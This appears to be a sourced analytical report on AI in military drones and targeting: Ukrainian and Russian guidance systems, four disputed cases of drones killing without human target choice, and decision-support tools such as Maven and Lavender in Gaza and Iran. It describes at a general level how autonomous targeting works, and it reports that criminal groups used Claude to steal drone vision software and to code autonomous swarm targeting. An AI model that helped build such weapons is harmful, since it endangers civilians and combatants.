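In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it acquired that year. In September 2025, The Fourth Law's module became standard on the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used Ukrainian FPV drones. In November, The Gaze reported that dozens of types of guidance module were in circulation, some in thousands of drones. Even if 30 types had each been fitted to 5,000 drones, the total would be 150,000, about 6 per cent of the FPV drones that the procurement agency delivered in 2025. The Kyiv Independent nevertheless calls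 AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. There seems to be no published figure for the share of drones with AI in 2026. That year, Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* still described drones as mostly flown by pilots.

The best figure for 2026 covers a single model, the Hornet. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source, who spoke to Janes on 2 September, and the figure counts munitions used, not hits. Janes places the targets inside Russia, though other accounts mostly describe attacks on supply roads in occupied Ukraine.

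But other evidence points the same way. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometres quadrupled between February and April 2026. Russian military channels have also admitted steady losses to Hornets, which they have no obvious reason to exaggerate. The article puts the price of a Hornet at $6,000, so 10,000 would cost $60 million, about as much as 430 Hellfire missiles.

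### Were the sceptics of 2025 wrong?

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away and the drones had trouble following targets that moved. A Ukrainian company commander said soldiers were concentrating on fibre-optic drones instead.

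The institute's judgement about scale is now out of date, since more than 10,000 Hornets in a summer is use at scale. Axe, who reports Jajcay's complaints, thinks that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem behind them. It is less clear whether the manufacturer's complaint about FPV drones is out of date. The Fourth Law showed NPR a drone following a moving car over the last 500 metres, but this was a company demonstration on its own test field. The manufacturer who made the complaint had also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, which fits the success of the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone. Even Hornets miss, sometimes because the software fails to allow for a small obstacle in the way.

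The sceptics have been right for longer about machines choosing targets by themselves. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the institute, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived, but could plausibly do so within a few years. Neither statement rules out individual attacks in which a drone chooses its own target. A Ukrainian developer interviewed alongside Stepanenko said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

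### Interceptor drones

The case for letting software finish, or even start, an attack is strongest when the target is another drone. Russia sends large numbers of Shahed-type drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact, against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine increasingly tries to destroy them with small interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles.

Steering an interceptor drone into a Shahed by hand is difficult because Shaheds are fast and newer ones manoeuvre to escape. Ukraine's air force said in August 2026 that up to two-thirds of the Russian drones in some attacks had jet engines (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). If the interceptor and its target approach each other at 100 metres per second, a half-second video delay means they are 50 metres closer than the pilot sees. Ukraine also has to guard a vast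 area with few pilots. Navies automated their guns for similar reasons, but an interceptor crew usually has minutes to decide whether to launch, and mostly the last few seconds are too fast for a person.

The ethical question changes with a Shahed because nobody is on board, as with the missiles that Phalanx shoots at, and letting the drone through may kill people in the city below. The danger, as with Patriot, is mistaking an aircraft with people in it for the threat. Wreckage can also kill people on the ground, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

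In late 2025, Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI, unlike the Merops, another Perennial Autonomy product. Around the same time, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that a fully automated system did not exist yet but that "some devices" had part of it, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Azhnyuk, who was testing his own interceptors, predicted that there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026, but no public count shows whether he was right.

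### How the ability spreads

Much of this technology began as consumer electronics. Azhnyuk used to make cameras that let people watch their pets remotely. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for drones that filmed athletes, then adapted it for reconnaissance drones. It has sent about 1,000 of these to Ukraine. Ukrainian developers also build on free image-recognition software and train small models that can run on cheap computers.

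The chips are just as easy to find. One Russian attack drone examined in 2025 reportedly contained a Jetson, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 parts relevant to AI in Russian drones. American companies accounted for about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, mostly ordinary commercial products. Export controls can make such parts more expensive and slower to get, but they did not keep these parts out of Russia.

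Because the same module fits many kinds of drone, an army can add guidance to models it already owns and then improve them through software updates. An update can enable every compatible drone to recognise a new vehicle, and could also remove the requirement for the pilot's approval.

Ukraine can also train the software on its drone footage, which amounted to 228 years of video in 2024, according to Forces News. It is offering this data to allies, so a foreign company can train a classifier on footage from the war without sending drones to the front.

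The two armies constantly copy each other. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in 2023, and in February 2024 a Ukrainian minister promised an equivalent. Ukraine also followed Russia in using fibre-optic drones. CSIS reports that either side can reproduce captured hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software slower to copy. Russian forces took apart a captured Hornet drone in the spring of 2026 but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

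Espionage can sometimes reveal details of a drone's design that engineers can't recover from wreckage. In September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that a hacking group it links to Russian espionage had stolen the complete development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic said the group had used its AI model, Claude, throughout its operations.

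The same document describes a separate group in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones, meant to let them select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic believes the group was a small team of freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state organisation. The members claimed to have money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. They began in mid-May 2026 and got as far as running simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any of their drones flew, and says it banned the accounts.

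Anthropic is the only source for this case, and it has an interest in showing that it catches such users. But it also had to admit that its own product had helped them. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance programming. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving a drone's software.

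## Have drones killed people without a human choosing the target?

Drones have probably killed people whom no human had chosen as targets, but nobody has published proof. The claim rests mainly on four cases: fighting in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about 2024, attacks by Russia's V2U drone in 2025, and a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The physical evidence is strongest for Zaporizhzhia, but people had chosen the place to attack in that case. At Chasiv Yar, people apparently chose only an area, but the main evidence is the account of a man whose company makes drones.

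### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government went on the offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked Tripoli the year before. Turkey sent the government advisers, armed drones and other weapons, despite a UN arms embargo. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the embargo, wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

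Only a few sentences in the 548-page document concern autonomy. They led to headlines such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), although Axios noted that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died in the attack.

The panel's wording is weaker than the headlines. Because of the word "or", the first sentence would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack on soldiers. The sentence about connectivity describes what the munitions could do, and a munition with terminal guidance can finish an attack without a connection to the operator once the operator has marked the target. The panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", and "find" suggests that the munition searched for its own targets. But the panel described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 did this, and did not state that one killed anybody.

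Some later accounts also misread the phrase "significant casualties". In the panel's text, Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems suffered them. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, applied the phrase to Haftar's forces in general, and Brookings applied it to an attack on a convoy. Crews may well have died in the Pantsirs, but the panel was not referring to soldiers killed in a convoy.

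The physical evidence shows only that the weapon was in Libya. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of a Kargu-2 found there. According to its list of embargo breaches, the panel identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The panel bases its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and comments on social media. The French military website Theatrum Belli points out that the investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. It is hard to see how investigators without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could have known that no operator was in contact with the drones.

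Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied the allegation. The EurAsian Times quoted STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, as saying that an attack needs "a manual operator pressing a button", who can still cancel it afterwards. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded that Turkey had the technology for autonomous attacks but said that its forces kept people in control, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both had an interest in denying it. The panel held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, and complained that Turkey had not answered its questions in detail. Neither denial included flight records from Libya, so the denials are no better documented than the allegation.

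Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first writers to draw attention to it, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" machine learning was used in the attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to say which weapon caused which deaths. McDonald's caution seems right, because nobody outside the forces involved can say who chose the target of any Kargu-2 attack in Libya, how long before impact they chose it, what they knew or whether they could have stopped the attack.

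### The test near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a much more specific account to New Scientist in June 2026. He said that about two years earlier, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front with no radio link and let them attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) places the attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and describes it as a single test mission.

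According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the drones had instructions to fly three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes, and then switch to what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode". An AI model on board then searches for targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The people who launched the drones could not watch the video.

If he is right, these drones were autonomous weapons under both the ICRC's and the American definitions. Nobody chose which soldiers or vehicles to hit. The last human decision came when the drones were still at least ten minutes and three kilometres from the first strike. In ten minutes a person can walk 800 metres, and a truck at 40 kilometres an hour can cover almost seven kilometres. The people who launched the drones therefore could not be sure who would be in the area when the search began. Another drone could have kept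 watch for them, but the published accounts do not mention one. Even if they could see the area, they could not have called off an attack, because the quadcopters had no radio link.

The evidence that anyone died is indirect. Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded from what they saw that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Both armies were also using artillery and piloted drones around Chasiv Yar, and Kokhanovskyy's published account includes no explanation of how anyone told one cause of death from another. No footage of the attack seems to be public.

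The attack also achieved less than his description suggested. Ten drones apparently destroyed one truck and killed about two soldiers. Several may have hit the same target, and others may have missed or found nothing. One academic whom New Scientist consulted inferred from the attack that keeping humans in the loop must be more effective. That is possible, but the army might equally have stopped because of its own policy, or because drones with terminal guidance were good enough.

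Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so he had reason to make the technology sound formidable. But he was describing something that Ukrainian policy forbids, at an event where Ukrainian officials also spoke, which makes it less likely that he invented the whole story. He could still have exaggerated how well the drones worked.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, but Ukraine buys thousands of drones with terminal guidance, so the ban cannot be that broad. Tom's Hardware more plausibly reports that the ban covers fully autonomous targeting of people in that stage.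 Officials at the press event indicated that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax it.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out other tests, of an entirely autonomous system (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings, *NYT* (2026), adds that these tests were taking place in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and that no one had reported any deaths from them.

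Fedorov is a better source than Kokhanovskyy on whether Ukraine tests weapons that select their own targets, because he had run the ministry. But he was talking about Crimea, so his remarks do not confirm what happened near Chasiv Yar. The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that nobody died. If the drones in Crimea had no link either, they would not have sent back pictures of what they hit, and Russia seldom has a reason to publicise its losses.

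### Russia's V2U

Ukraine has also accused Russia of using a drone that picks its own targets. On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published what it had learned from captured examples of the V2U, a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Russia first used it in combat that February, in the Sumy region. The HUR said the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

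Ukrainian investigators found that the V2U carries a good camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module, and a drive that could hold images of the terrain for navigation. It also has a mobile-network router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. A Russian pilot can therefore use Ukraine's own phone network to fly the drone by hand and choose the target on video, as with any FPV drone.

These parts show that the V2U could work with or without a pilot, but not how the Russians used it on a given day. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) adds that nobody outside Russia knows what kinds of object the software has learned to attack. A howitzer is fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like one, but soldiers on both sides often travel in ordinary cars that look the same as civilians' cars.

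The worst allegation concerns Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them had formed a circle above the village and then dived towards vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He said the drones' wings were painted different colours so that they could recognise each other and stay in formation.

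Assuming that the drones chose the targets and that the targets were civilian, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The software may have been unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or its developers may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because soldiers use them. A third explanation is that Russian pilots chose the market themselves over the phone network. Russian pilots have attacked civilians with ordinary drones, so the attack on civilians is not evidence of a machine's mistake.

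It is also unclear whether anyone died. Calibre Defence calls the incident an "attempted strike", and neither article gives any casualties.

Beskrestnov believed at the time that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day partly to train their software. To do that, Russia would need to get the footage back over a link or by recovering the drones, since a drone that explodes usually destroys its recording. In September 2025 several Ukrainian outlets, again citing Beskrestnov, reported that the V2U could now operate without a link. If this ability was new in September, pilots could probably still have been in contact with the drones over Velykyi Burluk in May.

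OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an incident database, nevertheless records the market attack as harm caused by an autonomous drone and lists death among the types of harm. Software wrote the entry from the September news articles. The entry repeats Beskrestnov's account without the doubts and adds no evidence.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

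On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and drone experts told Kramer that the drone had no human pilot and was meant to pick its exact target by itself.

They based this on wreckage from the attack and from other Molniyas that had struck the city:

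- The drones carried cameras but no antennas. According to Meduza, the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody could steer the drones or call them off near the target.
- Each had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars and is powerful enough to recognise objects in video.
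- The module was not encrypted. Investigators found stored images of the terrain on it, for visual navigation.
- They could also read the code, which they said showed what the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The code seems to be better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia module, which Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called "the best proof." Of the four findings, only the code bears directly on whether a person or software was supposed to choose the target. Companies put Jetson computers like this module in many drones, including Skydio's reconnaissance drones, and they can run navigation or terminal guidance just as well as software that selects targets. Finding one in a wreck shows only that the drone had enough computing power to run such software.

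Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons. They showed reporters debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. But Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Other Molniyas had landed without exploding, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July, so investigators had several examples to compare. That makes their account of this type of drone quite credible, though what happened inside the one that exploded is less certain.

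Even if every finding is correct, the drone did not choose its victims. People had programmed it to fly to that petrol station and find an object its software recognised, which the investigators think was most likely a propane tank. Bubynets and the two men died because they were close to a place that someone had decided to attack, and because the drone hit a wall before it reached the object.

This weapon's classification may differ between the American and ICRC definitions. Under the US directive, the operator arguably selected a "specific target group" (the tanks and pumps) by sending the drone to one petrol station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition, it was probably autonomous, because any matching object could trigger the attack. But it could only attack within the station's grounds, where there were far fewer possible targets than in the valley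 in the earlier example.

The answers to the other questions are clearer than in Libya. The people who planned the attack made their last decision before launch, and nobody could reverse it because the drone had no antenna. They did not know who would be at the pumps, but they must have known that customers and staff might be. According to local air-defence officials, Russia had been aiming these experimental drones at petrol-station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have exploded at a propane tank, possibly killing more people, so humans made the decision that most endangered civilians.

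Kramer's title describes the drone as "guided entirely by AI", which is fair for the flight but not for the choice of target. How much the software chooses depends on how large an area people give it. If the planners had entered a district instead of one petrol station, the same kind of software could presumably have looked for propane tanks anywhere in it. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov says that the MS001, a version of the Shahed drone with the same Nvidia module, identifies targets without coordinates and attacks the most valuable one. He describes what the drone can do but does not link it to a particular death.

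### Which case was the first?

Commentators have called three of these cases a possible first. In 2021 Axios wrote that the Libya case, if confirmed, would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning. In 2026 Small Wars Journal said that the Chasiv Yar case, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. Bondar makes a narrower claim about Zaporizhzhia, that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

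Without qualifications like these, the first case is much older. Landmines, which Kallenborn described to Live Science as "essentially simple autonomous weapons", have always killed people nobody selected, and a Harpy that dives on a radar may kill the radar's crew in the same way. The UN panel's list of weapons sent to the Libyan government's side includes a Harpy, which attracted far less attention than the Kargu-2 even though the panel identified it seven weeks earlier, on 6 April 2020.

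The death of the American pilot Nathan White in 2003 also fits a broad definition because, as with the soldiers near Chasiv Yar, no human had chosen his F/A-18 as the target of the Patriot missile that hit it. However, Patriot is not a drone, and its users meant it to shoot at missiles.

Kallenborn thinks AI still makes a real difference. A weapon that responds only to radar signals will not attack a child in the street, because no child carries "a high-powered radar in their backpack", as he told The Verge. Software that looks for soldiers in video might mistake the child for one. This is a good argument for treating camera-guided weapons separately, because their target profiles include people and everyday vehicles. Chasiv Yar is the earliest of the four cases with a specific claim that a weapon visually recognised a person or a truck and killed someone without a human choosing that target,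 though the claim still depends on Kokhanovskyy.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu argues that whether the weapon could spare people protected by law matters more than which death came first. Commanders can avoid much of the danger to civilians by using such drones only where no civilians are present. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are harder to protect, because image recognition may not detect that someone is unconscious or too injured to throw away a weapon. Retreating troops, like those in Libya, are especially likely to include such people. If Kokhanovskyy's drones attacked everything they saw, as he says they did, they would have failed Nasu's test.

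### Why a drone without a link leaves so little evidence

Witnesses cannot tell by looking at a drone whether anyone is controlling it. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the same point and adds that even taking the weapon apart may not settle the matter, because the difference between an autonomous attack and a manual one can be a single software setting. It also treats the claims of interested parties as unreliable, since companies exaggerate the intelligence of their products and users have reason to insist that a human was in the loop.

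Radio monitoring helps investigators, but a drone may transmit nothing for several reasons. It may be choosing its own target, flying to fixed coordinates, or following a truck that a pilot marked before the link failed. A pilot may also be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable until impact. Investigators can rule out the last possibility if they find no cable, but they need the drone's software to distinguish between the others.

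The investigators at Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones had failed to explode and that the Russians had not encrypted the module. If it had been encrypted, they would have learned only that the drones had a camera, a common computer and no antennas. Even readable code shows only what a drone was able to attack. To establish what it chose on a particular flight, investigators would need a record from that flight of the object it locked onto, and the published accounts do not mention one.

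Even when a drone has a radio, it is hard to tell whether anyone was using it. It may be possible with the V2U, which connects through a Ukrainian mobile network, because the phone company may have records of how much data the drone's SIM card was sending. A steady stream of video just before the attack on Velykyi Burluk would suggest that a pilot was watching. Nobody seems to have published such records.

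The attacker's own records may not help much either. According to Small Wars Journal, drones with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video feed. Near Chasiv Yar, the people who launched the drones knew the programming but had to send other drones to find out what had been hit. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials knew who had died but had to work out the programming from wreckage. If a Ukrainian drone with no data link killed a soldier behind Russian lines, the evidence on both sides might fail to show that no human had chosen the target.

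## Is a human in control when software proposes the targets?

A person can approve every strike and still have little control over who gets killed. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. Because a human makes the final decision, it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the person approving a strike may have no time to check the recommendation, nothing to check it against, or a commander who expects approval. Approval is then nominal, meaning it satisfies the rule that a human must decide but gives that person hardly any influence on the result.

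Human approval has political value for a government even when the approver can do little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which support for military AI fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, and a government can avoid it by keeping a human approver.

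### How data becomes a list

The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Planners can click and drag to put together a strike plan in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel an attack needs. Anthropic's Claude summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

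Software that proposes targets has to link records about the same place or person, then compare the combined records with a description of what the army is looking for. Some systems score each candidate and list those above a cut-off. Whoever sets the cut-off strongly influences how many mistakes are on the list, even before anyone reviews the targets for approval.

Suppose a million adults live in an area and 30,000 of them are fighters. Software that recognises 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will list 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people. More than a quarter of the names are wrong, even though the software judged 99 per cent of the non-fighters correctly. To reduce that share to a tenth, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about three in every thousand non-fighters.

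An approver typically sees the software's output, such as a name or location, a category like "naval facility", a proposed weapon, and perhaps a score. It is much harder to tell how old the underlying records are, whether two sources agree only because one copied the other, or what evidence never entered the system.

### Lavender and Gospel

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes,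 for possible air strikes.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets rather than people. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" in an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list came home, often to their family. So an officer who approved a name was often approving an attack on a house with other people in it.

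One of Abraham's sources said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, and used that time to make sure the person was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). A woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake, because the armed groups' fighters are men. But the check could not catch a man whom Lavender had confused with a militant, or a man who merely knew several militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

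The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a manual check of several hundred names. On a list of 37,000, that would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The true error rate may have been higher, because the check used the army's own judgement of who belonged to Hamas. One source said that the training data had included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

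The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The denial about AI is largely a dispute about words, since a database that cross-references sources and brings up suspects is a decision-support system whether or not anyone calls it AI. The claim about independent checks directly contradicts the officers, but the rule alone doesn't show that analysts followed it.

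There is now little doubt that Israel has such systems. The Israeli military described Gospel on its website in November 2023, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written in November 2026 by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, treats Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender as settled. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent are less certain because they still rest on the accounts of anonymous officers. The officers were describing conduct they had taken part in, so they are less likely to have made it up, but the 20 seconds is one person's estimate. The army's approval records could settle whether the review was careful, but nobody seems to have published them. If one name in ten was wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about a tenth of the list, and a rejection rate close to zero would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

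### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, based on statements by senior officials, that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

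A day has 86,400 seconds. If a single person had approved all 1,000 strikes during that day, without a break, they would have had 86 seconds for each. With more approvers, the figure is

seconds per target = 86,400 × approvers on duty ÷ number of targets

| Approvers on duty at any time | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |

If two people must review each target separately, these times halve. No public account seems to give the number of people approving targets, so the total of 1,000 could reflect either a glance at each target or a fairly thorough review.

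The reviews also didn't have to happen on the same day as the strikes. According to Albergotti, US analysts normally compile lists of fixed targets over many years, military lawyers scrutinise them, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Ten reviewers with 48 hours could spend almost half an hour on each of 1,000 targets.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That could strengthen human control by giving analysts more time to read the documents that software gathers on a target, or weaken it if commanders use the time saved to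 attack more targets.

### The school in Minab

American forces appear to have hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate, according to Just Security.

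The evidence that old intelligence contributed is strong. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. The school had its own website, but American targeting records still listed the building as part of the base.

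An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strikes because the computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. An approver could have looked at the target for an hour and still not seen that note, though an internet search might have found the school.

The Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). This was not automation bias,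 because the commanders overrode the software's warning rather than deferring to the software.

The role of AI is much less clear, and accounts of it have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more likely. Albergotti's sources agreed, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it had listed long before. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline overstates that finding, since it mentions only the AI system. By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according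 to EconoTimes.

These accounts can all be true. People may have put the building on the list years ago, and Maven may have drawn on that list when it recommended the site. The software would not have made the original mistake, but a reviewer could easily take its recommendation as new, independent evidence when it rested on the same old record.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but whether that person was in control also depends on what they knew.

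Specialists quoted in UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* say Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That is a good reason to check Maven's identifications, but it explains little about the Minab strike, where the main problem was an outdated label on a building that analysts already knew about.

American forces made similar mistakes before Minab. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. So we can't conclude from Minab that AI has made such mistakes more frequent.

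The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. An initial damage assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs the war, reportedly submitted an investigation in April. An official told Cohen that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. The public therefore knows about the causes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to blame the software and others the analysts.

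### Do people correct the software?

Experiments can measure how often people change a correct answer because a machine disagrees, which wartime reports can't. The largest such study on a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, none of them from the opinion survey, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first answered on their own. Some then received a suggestion, which they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people switched as they varied the difficulty of the task and the supposed competence of the adviser.

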